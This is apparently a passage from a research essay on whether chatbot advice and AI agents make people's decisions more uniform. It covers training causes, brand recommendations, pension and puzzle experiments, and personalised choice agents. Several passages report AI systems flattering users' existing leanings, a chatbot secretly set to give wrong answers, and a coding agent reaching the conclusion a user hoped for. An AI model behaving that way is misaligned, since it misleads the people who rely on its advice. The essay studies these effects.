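Real users usually do have requirements, and their differences can still affect the result when they delegate. In the experimental marketplace of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them as buyers or sellers. The deals were, if anything, more varied than when people bargained directly with one another. Users' personality and gender helped predict the outcomes even though the agents had no information about either, because different people wrote different instructions. So delegation raises w to 1, but the agents won't necessarily all do the same thing. The risk of convergence is greatest when people hand over a choice and say little about what they want.

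Budgets keep people's choices different more reliably. Someone with $300 to spend can't follow advice to buy a $1,200 phone. People also have information about their own health, family or workplace that the assistant lacks. This could keep their choices different too if they used it at the right moments, but they may not. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecast. They tended to give the forecast the same weight whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked, which raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 percent.

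People making decisions also have different motives from writers. Writers often want to be original, and those whom Jo and Raghavan paid for originality copied less from the AI, possibly because they expected its text to be generic. People buying a washing machine usually want a good one and don't mind if their neighbours own the same model. If they trust the assistant's advice, they have little reason to depart from it. In this respect, the case for expecting less diversity looks stronger for decisions than for stories. The exceptions are decisions where people benefit from choosing differently from others, such as applying for a course with few places.

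### Experiments with real choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran the broadest direct test. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money between savings and shares, giving to a stranger, and estimating a tax bill. Most tasks involved real money, though usually only a few dollars. Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving the stranger a little or a lot. They then made their decision either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes.

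Without the chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After an ordinary chat, they were 0.81 apart, about a fifth closer. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the conversations would push the two groups further apart, because chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. Of the considerations this chatbot raised, 62 percent did support the user's leaning, but it evidently raised enough on the other side to change some decisions.

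In another condition, the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning. The supporting share rose to 77 percent, and the distance between the groups was statistically indistinguishable from the distance without any chat. This is close to the case in the model where advice repeats what each person already thinks and variety stays the same.

A smaller gap between the two groups' averages doesn't directly measure variety, because people also differ within each group. If the leanings were evenly split and the spread within each group stayed the same, the ordinary chatbot would have reduced the total variance by about 10 percent, or about 3 percent in a population where 30 percent of people asked it. If every user had instead moved a fifth of the way towards a common point, the variance among users would have fallen by more than a third. Some of the convergence was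 towards correct answers, which stories don't have. On tasks with a right answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after an ordinary chat.

Testing a chatbot on its own can wrongly suggest that it will give everyone the same advice. In a donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT-5.5 on its own, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When it talked with participants, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Its suggestions also varied at least as much as theirs, with a standard deviation of £18.40 compared with £16.30. Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the model accommodating each user's perspective.

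## Do chatbots give different people the same advice?

ChatGPT-5.5 gave the same answer about the charity donation all 20 times, although models pick words partly by chance, so its answers could have differed. People who use different companies' assistants could also get different advice. In practice, answers often vary little, whether they come from one model or several, partly because of how companies build the models.

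### Why answers cluster

Each company gathers its own text for the first stage of training, but from the same internet. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that many leading models may draw on overlapping collections, especially ones based on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. If those pages mention one brand of drill far more than any other, every model trained on them becomes likely to name that brand. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, Emily Wenger of Duke University explains that earlier machine learning research found that models trained on the same data end up with similar properties. The evidence for commercial chatbots is indirect because companies rarely publish their training data.

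Companies then train the model to answer questions, usually in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, called preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that people tend to favour text that feels familiar in these comparisons, which it calls "typicality bias". According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters lean towards the answer that the original model was already more likely to produce, even when both are equally correct, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect.

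A mild taste for the familiar can narrow a model's answers considerably. In the standard form of preference training, the ideal new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(rating / β),

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose raters like several answers equally, apart from a familiarity bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability. The new probability is then proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, each probability is squared and then rescaled so that they add up to 100 percent. Answers that the model used to give 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time now appear 78, 20 and 2 percent of the time.

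Experiments broadly support this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu, who found that imitation training preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model's repeated answers all meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of truthfulness. Some of that is desirable, since questions about facts should get consistent answers. Consistent with this account, Padmakumar and He found that essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with the original GPT-3. However, variety falls at different stages in different models, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that some models' output is more varied than the human data it should match.

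Sometimes the cause is much more specific. Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. *Character-Name Concentration* also describes their work.

The last step is picking the words. Many systems use top-p sampling, which chooses only from the most probable words whose combined probability reaches some total, such as 90 percent. If three words have probabilities of 60, 32 and 8 percent, the first two pass 90, so the third can never appear. Raising another setting, temperature, makes unlikely words more likely, but it can't always restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should have chosen evenly among several options. More than 94 percent of the time, it gave the same one. In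 some cases the most probable option was over a million times as probable as an alternative. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces that ratio to its square root, which is still more than 1,000 to 1.

Chatbots can often describe an even spread of options but fail to produce one in their own answers. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this ability by asking the chatbot to list possible answers with a probability for each, though few people ask for a restaurant recommendation that way.

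These mechanisms explain why one model repeats itself. For different companies' models to agree, the companies must also build them in similar ways. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* lists similar model designs, the same task of predicting the next word, and overlapping methods of later training. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared two openly documented families of models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. The average distance between the two families' answers, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.252 after imitation training to 0.172 after preference training. So preference training seems to make different models' answers more alike, as well as narrowing the range of answers each model gives. Both families come from the Allen Institute for AI, though, so they may have more in common than rival companies' models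 do.

### How alike are the answers?

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people the same three tests of verbal creativity, such as thinking of uses for a fork or naming ten unrelated words. Individual models did as well as people or better, but the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. Because several models came from the same company, the main statistical tests used only seven, one from each developer, and still found this similarity. Telling the models to be more creative increased variety only slightly. Raising the temperature increased it more but soon produced gibberish, Dolan reports. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old, and naming unrelated words is a very different task from choosing a pension.

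In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and gave each one to 25 models, 50 times per model. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

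Comparing answers to the same question with answers to unrelated requests can overstate repetition, because any two answers to one question share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much less than the raw scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, unlike Wenger and Kenett.

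Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of the original examples, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. The 750 answers contained 37 different comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier, but 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Some answers listed several metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85 percent used the river. For advice, that share matters more than the number of different comparisons, because rare alternatives make little difference when 85 percent of people hear the same suggestion.

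Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so fixing the problem doesn't necessarily require retraining the models. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to help models escape obvious ideas. It found that the ideas became more novel, but models from different companies still produced similar ones, with a strong leaning towards digital technology.

The evidence conflicts on whether models are becoming more alike in the content of their answers. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that showed a significant change in repetition, and different models moved apart on 14 of the 21 that showed a significant change in the differences between them. Some of the largest changes were in habits that hardly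 affect a decision, such as how an answer ends. On content, the distance between models fell by 10 percent according to embeddings but rose by 9.6 percent when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with people's judgements of meaning.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues counted factual claims instead. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, to 27 systems released over about three years. They split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse (e raised to the power of the Shannon entropy).

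Variety rose over time in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, so search was at least 18.7 percent more varied. Models made more varied claims when they could look things up, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. The comparison with search covers the information available rather than what people read, and if everyone reads only the first result, search also gives them all the same information.

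Qiu and colleagues, who repeated identical requests, found more repetition, while Wright and colleagues, who combined answers to 200 different requests, found more variety. Both findings can be right. Newer models may answer any one question more consistently but draw on a wider range of facts across many questions. If so, the variety in the advice people get will depend increasingly on how differently they ask.

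Longer tasks give AI agents more chances to diverge. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied using the same data. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each carried out the whole project 20 times. Codex tried about 18 versions of the statistical analysis per run and Claude Code tried about 53, compared with 16 per team in a sample of 20 human teams. The paper concludes that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and Claude Code exceeded it.

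This is good evidence against the idea that AI always settles on one standard approach. But the number of analyses measures variety within a run, and all 20 runs could have tried the same 53. The agents' plans were also more uniform than people's, with every agent run planning between 14 and 21 analyses and the human teams between 4 and 21. The user's wishes strongly affected the conclusions, so two users hoping for opposite results might both get them. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, although the estimates barely changed.

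### Brands

Recommendations can be far more uniform than essays or research plans. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 40 times for up to five brands of cordless drill. All 240 lists named the same five brands: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. For hiking jackets, the models never named L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer.

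Brand awareness did little to predict whether the models recommended a brand. Google search volume was a better predictor. For drills and jackets, the models favoured premium brands over mass-market ones, so their advice may differ a good deal from what people now buy. If it does, the first shoppers to follow it could make purchases more varied overall, even though they all get the same advice.

These requests gave no information about the shopper. When Malthouse and colleagues described 20 different people, such as a beginner who learns from YouTube and builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35 percent of the drill lists and L.L.Bean in only 5 percent of the jacket lists. Using phrases from the brands' marketing raised these figures to 81 and 89 percent. The models evidently had information about both brands, but often left them out when given ordinary descriptions of a shopper's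 needs. The researchers had switched off web search, so consumer chatbots that search the web might give different lists.

A chatbot might recommend a familiar brand only because nothing else separates the products. Chu and Hou (2026) tested this in *Incumbent Advantage* with sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the price, rating, reviews and ingredients were identical, three models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. In head-to-head tests where the invented brand was clearly better, the models chose it about 97 percent of the time. A rating about 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7.3 percent lower, was enough for them to choose the invented brand half the time. A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave similar results.

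This is reassuring for new companies, but much less so for variety. A chatbot that sends 97 percent of shoppers to the better product concentrates their choices almost as much as one that sends them all to the famous brand. Advice varied most when the difference between products was small, largely because different models recommended different brands. When the invented brand's rating was slightly higher, the GPT model chose it 92 percent of the time and Gemini 83 percent, but Claude only 22 percent. In such cases, shoppers using several assistants would buy more varied products than shoppers all using the same one.

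Sellers can also change the advice. When one invented brand's description included made-up clinical evidence, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 percent to about 20 percent. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the real brand's share was back up to 94 percent, presumably because the claims no longer set any brand apart.

### Advice that depends on who asks

Chatbots that share a bias toward the status quo can still give people different advice, because people start from different situations. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a University of Waterloo study in which Wynes, Shah and Milardović posed as political staffers with policy dilemmas. One was whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. Averaged over all the dilemmas, six chatbots supported a measure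 about 70 percent of the time when the prompt described it as existing policy, but only about 34 percent of the time when it was new. The choice of chatbot explained just 6.2 percent of the variation.

If one city already has the turbine rule and another doesn't, the same chatbot is likely to advise the first to keep it and the second not to adopt it. This bias would tend to preserve differences between cities while making each city less likely to change. The researchers found no clear bias of this kind in advice on recipes or home heating, and only tentative signs of it in advice on cars. The recipe result doesn't show whether different users got different recipes.

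The best evidence that chatbots give different people different advice comes from research on personal finance. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for help with saving and investing. They then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5 percent higher when the simulation used requests written by men, people who scored well on financial literacy, or people who had already used AI for financial guidance.

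The gender gap arose partly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting less money into shares when women asked. To find out why, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that hadn't mentioned gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the label itself. Labels for race made almost no difference.

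But the advice would also remove much of the variety in people's finances. Many Americans of all ages have little in savings, whereas in the simulation virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30 and nearly everyone invested in the stock market. GPT-5.2 also tended to recommend round numbers and simple rules, which would lead many people to exactly the same figure. Switching to another company's assistant might not add much variety, since Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. Human advisers also have standard recommendations, however, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rumpf and others in which language models adjusted their recommendations to people's attitudes to risk far more than human advisers did. Someone who would otherwise have seen an adviser could therefore get more individual advice from a chatbot.

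A chatbot that responds to a user's traits may also give everyone with the same trait the same advice. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programmes to 360 invented students who differed in gender, nationality and wealth. Between 52 and 80 percent of the recommendations, depending on the model, were for universities in the United States or Britain. The model with the most varied recommendations named 481 universities in 58 countries, out of about 1,500 universities in a world ranking. The study didn't compare the recommendations with where real students apply, and many already favour those two countries. Shailya and colleagues also describe other research in which models asked where to move, travel or start a business consistently favoured some locations and neglected others.

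The models steered men towards engineering and computer science, women towards social sciences and development studies, and transgender students disproportionately towards gender studies and social work. Advice like this can separate students by gender without changing how many study each subject. Suppose 50 men and 50 women would each have split evenly between engineering and social science, but they all follow advice that sends the men to engineering and the women to social science. Each subject still has 50 students, so the HHI for the whole group stays at 0.5, but it rises from 0.5 to 1 within each gender.

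## How often do people ask for advice, and how far do they follow it?

Similar advice makes choices more alike only if people ask for it and act on it. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). According to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), about half of U.S. adults use chatbots, and 24 percent of all U.S. adults used one every day in February 2026.

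Fewer people use chatbots for help with their personal lives. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 5,119 adults in the same survey used them for emotional support. Good Morning America says 20 percent of chatbot users used them for medical advice and 20 percent for diet and fitness, but these are probably shares of all adults, which is how Pew appears to calculate its percentages.

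### How much of chatbot use concerns decisions

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closest to counting requests for help with decisions. The company's researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from unique users. A model classified about 6 percent of these as asking what the user should do in their own life. Of that 6 percent, 27 percent concerned health, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. Shopping had no category of its own. The researchers also excluded requests for objective information, so someone who asks which phone has the longest battery life and then buys it probably wouldn't be counted.

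Estimates of how often people ask chatbots for advice depend heavily on what counts as advice. By Anthropic's definition, health guidance makes up about 1.6 percent of conversations with Claude. The Decoder's *Over five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* counts messages that concern health in any way, which make up more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages. Some of those messages involve decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that people send ChatGPT 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including requests to compare plans.

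Most users can still ask about personal decisions even if only a small share of conversations are about them. If every conversation had a 6 percent chance of being about a personal decision, someone who had 20 conversations would have a 71 percent chance of asking about at least one such decision. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users were also sending 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The count of kinds of task is cumulative, so it can't go down.

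None of these figures is an adoption share, because companies count conversations with their chatbots but not the decisions people make without them. If a fifth of adults ask chatbots for medical advice, and do so for an average of one health decision in four, the adoption share for health decisions is 5 percent. At that level, the variance in the earlier savings example would fall by only about 3 percent. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

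### What people say they did

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most of the 2,302 participants, a representative sample of the UK population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal issues said they had followed its advice. In the control group, 59.5 percent said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies.

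The researchers gave GPT-4o some participants' personal details and survey answers. Of these participants, 77.7 percent reported following the advice, compared with 73.6 percent of the other participants. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points.

These percentages don't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour. Someone who already planned to see a doctor about a sore knee can truthfully report following GPT-4o's advice to see one. Someone who received six suggestions and tried only the easiest can also report following the advice. People may also misremember, or give the answer they think researchers want, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. The control group doesn't solve these problems, because it received different advice on a different subject. The trial is still good evidence that few people dismiss a chatbot's advice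 outright.

### The pension experiment

Researchers can measure how far people follow advice by randomly giving them different advice and comparing their choices. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55, all in workplace pension plans that let members choose their own investments. Each participant first divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, from one that guaranteed the original sum to several very volatile ones. They then saw an AI's recommended split beside their own and could revise theirs. Their bonus, up to 30,000 won (roughly $20), depended on how their final portfolio did in a computer simulation.

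Half of the participants saw a recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw one from GPT-4o. Both models had received the same product information and the same request for high returns with less volatility, but GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was much riskier. Each model's answers also varied. Choi and colleagues asked each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. The recommendations varied far more than the lists of cordless drills did, although both models came from the same company.

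To compare whole portfolios, the researchers placed each one on a line running from GPT-4o's recommendation, at 0, to GPT-4 Turbo's, at 1. If **c** and **a** are the lists of eleven percentages in the cautious and aggressive recommendations, and **p** is a person's own list, the position is

(**a** − **c**) · (**p** − **c**) / |**a** − **c**|²,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. After adjusting for where people started, those who saw the aggressive recommendation finished 0.37 further along the line than those who saw the cautious one. Pass-through was therefore 37 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 43 percent. The table shows how the advice affected particular features of the portfolios.

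| Feature of the portfolio | GPT-4 Turbo's advice | GPT-4o's advice | Gap in advice | Gap in final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the five riskiest products | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in the two safest products | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products held | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.8 | 28% |

Most participants (81 percent) revised their portfolios, and 95 percent of those who did moved towards the recommendation they had seen. On average, revisers moved about halfway (51 percent) to the recommendation. The average across all participants, counting those who didn't revise as zero, was 41 percent. The 41 percent figure differs from the 37 percent pass-through because it measures each person's move along their own path to the recommendation, while pass-through compares group averages along a fixed line.

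Choi and colleagues don't report how much the final portfolios differed from person to person, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice made them more alike. The HHI they report measures how concentrated each person's own money was. An appendix describes "convergence toward a common portfolio", but this refers to the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. People who started with low ratios tended to improve, and people who started with high ones tended to get worse. Some of that could have happened without advice, since extreme scores often move towards the average on a second attempt. Two people can also have the same ratio while holding quite different products.

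Some convergence seems likely, because most people moved towards one of only two portfolios. But people who revised their portfolios also made changes that the recommendation didn't call for, and the average distance between a person's portfolio and the advice fell by only 21 percent. Using two models also helped to keep people different, because the half who didn't see GPT-4o's recommendation were pushed towards riskier products. The researchers recorded every portfolio before and after the advice, so they could calculate directly how much the variety between people changed.

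The 37 percent may not apply to real pensions. The choice was hypothetical, people made it only once, and everyone saw the recommendation whether they wanted it or not. People who ask for advice might follow it more closely.

### Wrong answers and moral advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a version of ChatGPT secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

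In the first experiment, people opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80 percent of the time, but doesn't mention that this figure excludes puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

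Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong. The difference is 39.5 percentage points out of a possible 100, similar to the pension result, but here it reflects both how often people consulted the chatbot and how far they followed it. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, their success rate was at least 72 percentage points higher if its answer was right than if it was wrong.

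Chatbots may also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy.

People also defer to AI on moral questions, which often have no agreed answer to check against. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday dilemmas in which language models persuaded participants as much as human advisers did, although participants rated the humans as more trustworthy. A model's past performance did not affect how persuasive it was. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. In the pension experiment, adding a short explanation to the recommendation also had no detectable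 effect on pass-through. If people check only whether advice seems sensible, a chatbot that always sounds sensible can influence them a lot, regardless of how good its reasoning is.

### Stakes, expertise and confidence

People should follow advice less when they know more than the adviser. If two estimates of the same quantity are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them gives the adviser's estimate a weight of

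own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance).

Someone whose typical error is the same as the chatbot's should give the chatbot's estimate a weight of 0.5. An expert whose typical error is half the chatbot's should give it a weight of 1² / (1² + 2²), or 0.2. So if a chatbot gives novices and experts the same advice, the advice should change the novices' choices more.

To apply this rule, people need to judge their own accuracy, and many do it badly. In the pension experiment, 27 percent of participants believed their original portfolio offered both a higher expected return and lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3 percent had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14 percent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. However, participants gave their opinion after making the decision, so some may have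 been justifying a choice to ignore the advice.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did better on a separate reasoning test accepted fewer. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, even though it was set up to give wrong answers about half the time. This added confidence could make people less likely to seek a second opinion.

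People have more reason to check advice when the stakes are higher, but checking doesn't always make them follow it less. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among people with neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

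Someone who changes career or chooses a pension may wait years for that kind of feedback. This may be one reason Luettgau and colleagues found no clear drop in how many people reported following advice as the stakes rose. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60 percent of people said they had followed it. Experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow advice, much as Jo and Raghavan's experienced participants copied more text.

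### When an agent makes the choice

People who receive advice and do nothing keep their original choice, as 19 percent of the pension participants did, but when people delegate a decision, the agent's choice goes ahead unless they step in. Choi and colleagues cite Madrian and Shea's finding that people often stick with the default in retirement saving. The inertia that limits pass-through from advice would therefore increase it under delegation.

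If users review a fraction v of an agent's picks and replace a fraction r of those with their own choices, pass-through is roughly 1 − vr. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected about one in five wrong answers. A shopper who reviews every purchase and rejects picks at that rate lets 80 percent through. One who reviews only a quarter of purchases and rejects the same proportion of those lets 95 percent through. People use agents partly to save the effort of comparing products, so many will probably review fewer purchases as they come to trust the agent.

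It is harder to establish how many people already delegate decisions. OpenAI describes a shift from "asking" ChatGPT questions to "doing" things with it. People are more than twice as likely to use it for "doing" at work as outside work, where "asking" is still the largest category. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* counts any request to produce an output or perform a task as "doing", including editing, coding and analysing data, so the figures don't separate someone who has an agent buy a washing machine from someone who has ChatGPT edit a letter.

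Some products only give advice, even though they seem to take over the decision. The Next Web describes an app called Moot, in which five AI characters debate a user's dilemma and vote on what the user should do, but the user can ignore the vote.

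## Does advice fitted to the user keep people different?

People who ask a chatbot the same question might still get different advice. Personalisation fits the answer to information about the user, and sycophancy fits it to what the user already thinks. Either could leave people as different as they would have been without the chatbot. For example, a horror fan would hear about horror films, and someone leaning towards quitting a job would hear reasons to quit.

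Advice fitted to each user could even push people further apart. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that training one model on many people's combined preferences makes opinions more uniform. But the paper warns that a model fitted too closely to each user could create filter bubbles, in which people see only what confirms their views, so it recommends limits on personalisation. Companies may not fully control how closely a chatbot fits its user. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a chatbot can come to agree with a user's opinions without anyone designing it to, for instance because it remembers past conversations.

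The savings model from earlier shows how close the fit has to be. Suppose the average unaided choice is m, and someone who would have chosen x gets the advice m + b(x − m). If b is 0, everyone hears the same number. If b is 1, each person hears the number they would have chosen anyway, and if b is more than 1, the advice exaggerates their differences. With m at $50 and b at 0.5, someone who would have saved $40 hears "$45". When everyone asks and gives the advice a weight of w, the variance becomes

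(1 − w + wb)²V.

The table shows the result at V = 100 for advice with a weight of 0.37 and for an agent that makes the choice itself.

| How closely the advice fits (b) | Variance with advice | Variance with delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 225 |

Advice that is halfway fitted to the user still removes a third of the variance, while an agent fitted halfway removes three quarters, so fitting matters most when people delegate decisions.

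### Agents that choose Facebook pages

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested agents that choose for the user. Their first study used the Facebook profiles of 1,000 Americans, from an app that offered personality tests between 2007 and 2012. The researchers randomly paired 100 pages that each person followed, such as those of Lady Gaga or the *New York Times*. GPT-4o then picked one page from each of the 50 pairs, once as a generic agent without any information about the person and once as a personalised agent. The personalised agent received the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a description of up to 20 lines that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

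The researchers scored each set of choices in three ways. Distinctiveness is based on the median number of followers the chosen pages had in the dataset, where Eminem had 12,353 and Edith Piaf had 69. They reversed this median so that a set of little-known pages scores high. The other two scores measure variety within one person's choices. Topical diversity is the normalised Shannon entropy of the pages' categories, such as music or sport. Psychological diversity measures how much the average personality of a page's followers differs across the chosen pages.

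Both agents picked pages that were more popular than those in the random draw, by d = 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. Both also covered a narrower range of topics, and this effect was larger for the personalised agent (0.31, compared with 0.21). Psychological diversity fell by 0.09 with the personalised agent and rose by 0.12 with the generic one. Compared with the generic agent, the personalised one therefore favoured popular pages less but narrowed each person's choices more.

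These effects are small and hard to interpret, because the study compared the agent's choices with random ones, not with people's own. People already followed both pages in each pair, so they had never chosen between them. If they too would have preferred the more popular page, the agent may have changed little. Matz and colleagues' next study gives some reason to think so, because people's own picks there were clearly more popular than random picks from the same catalogue. But an agent that can choose only from pages a person already follows can't send everyone to the same page. An agent with a free choice could have a much larger effect.

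### Agents that choose films, books and podcasts

The next study had a better baseline. Its 348 participants browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked at least ten items from each, making 12,097 choices in all. They had also uploaded their ChatGPT histories, from which GPT-5.2 wrote a short description of each person. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini choose the same number of items from the same catalogues, either with this description or with no information about the person. They measured popularity with outside figures, such as the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads. This time they calculated the score they call psychological diversity from embeddings of the items' descriptions, so it measures how varied the content was.

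The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's own (d = −2.20). If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random list from the generic agent would be less distinctive than a random person's list about 94 percent of the time. The personalised agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own (d = 0.74). Within each list, however, the generic agent's choices were more varied than people's own in both category and content (d = 0.29 for each), while the personalised agent's were less varied in content (d = −0.18) and about as varied in category.

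In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz attributes the narrowing to AI's tendency to "play it safe within a user's preferences". A summary by Columbia Business School, where Matz works, makes a broader claim, that people who rely on AI agents make choices that are both more like other people's and less varied over time. But neither of these two agents had both effects in this study, and no participant relied on an agent. The researchers generated the agents' lists separately, so the results show what agents would pick, and people might have rejected some of those picks.

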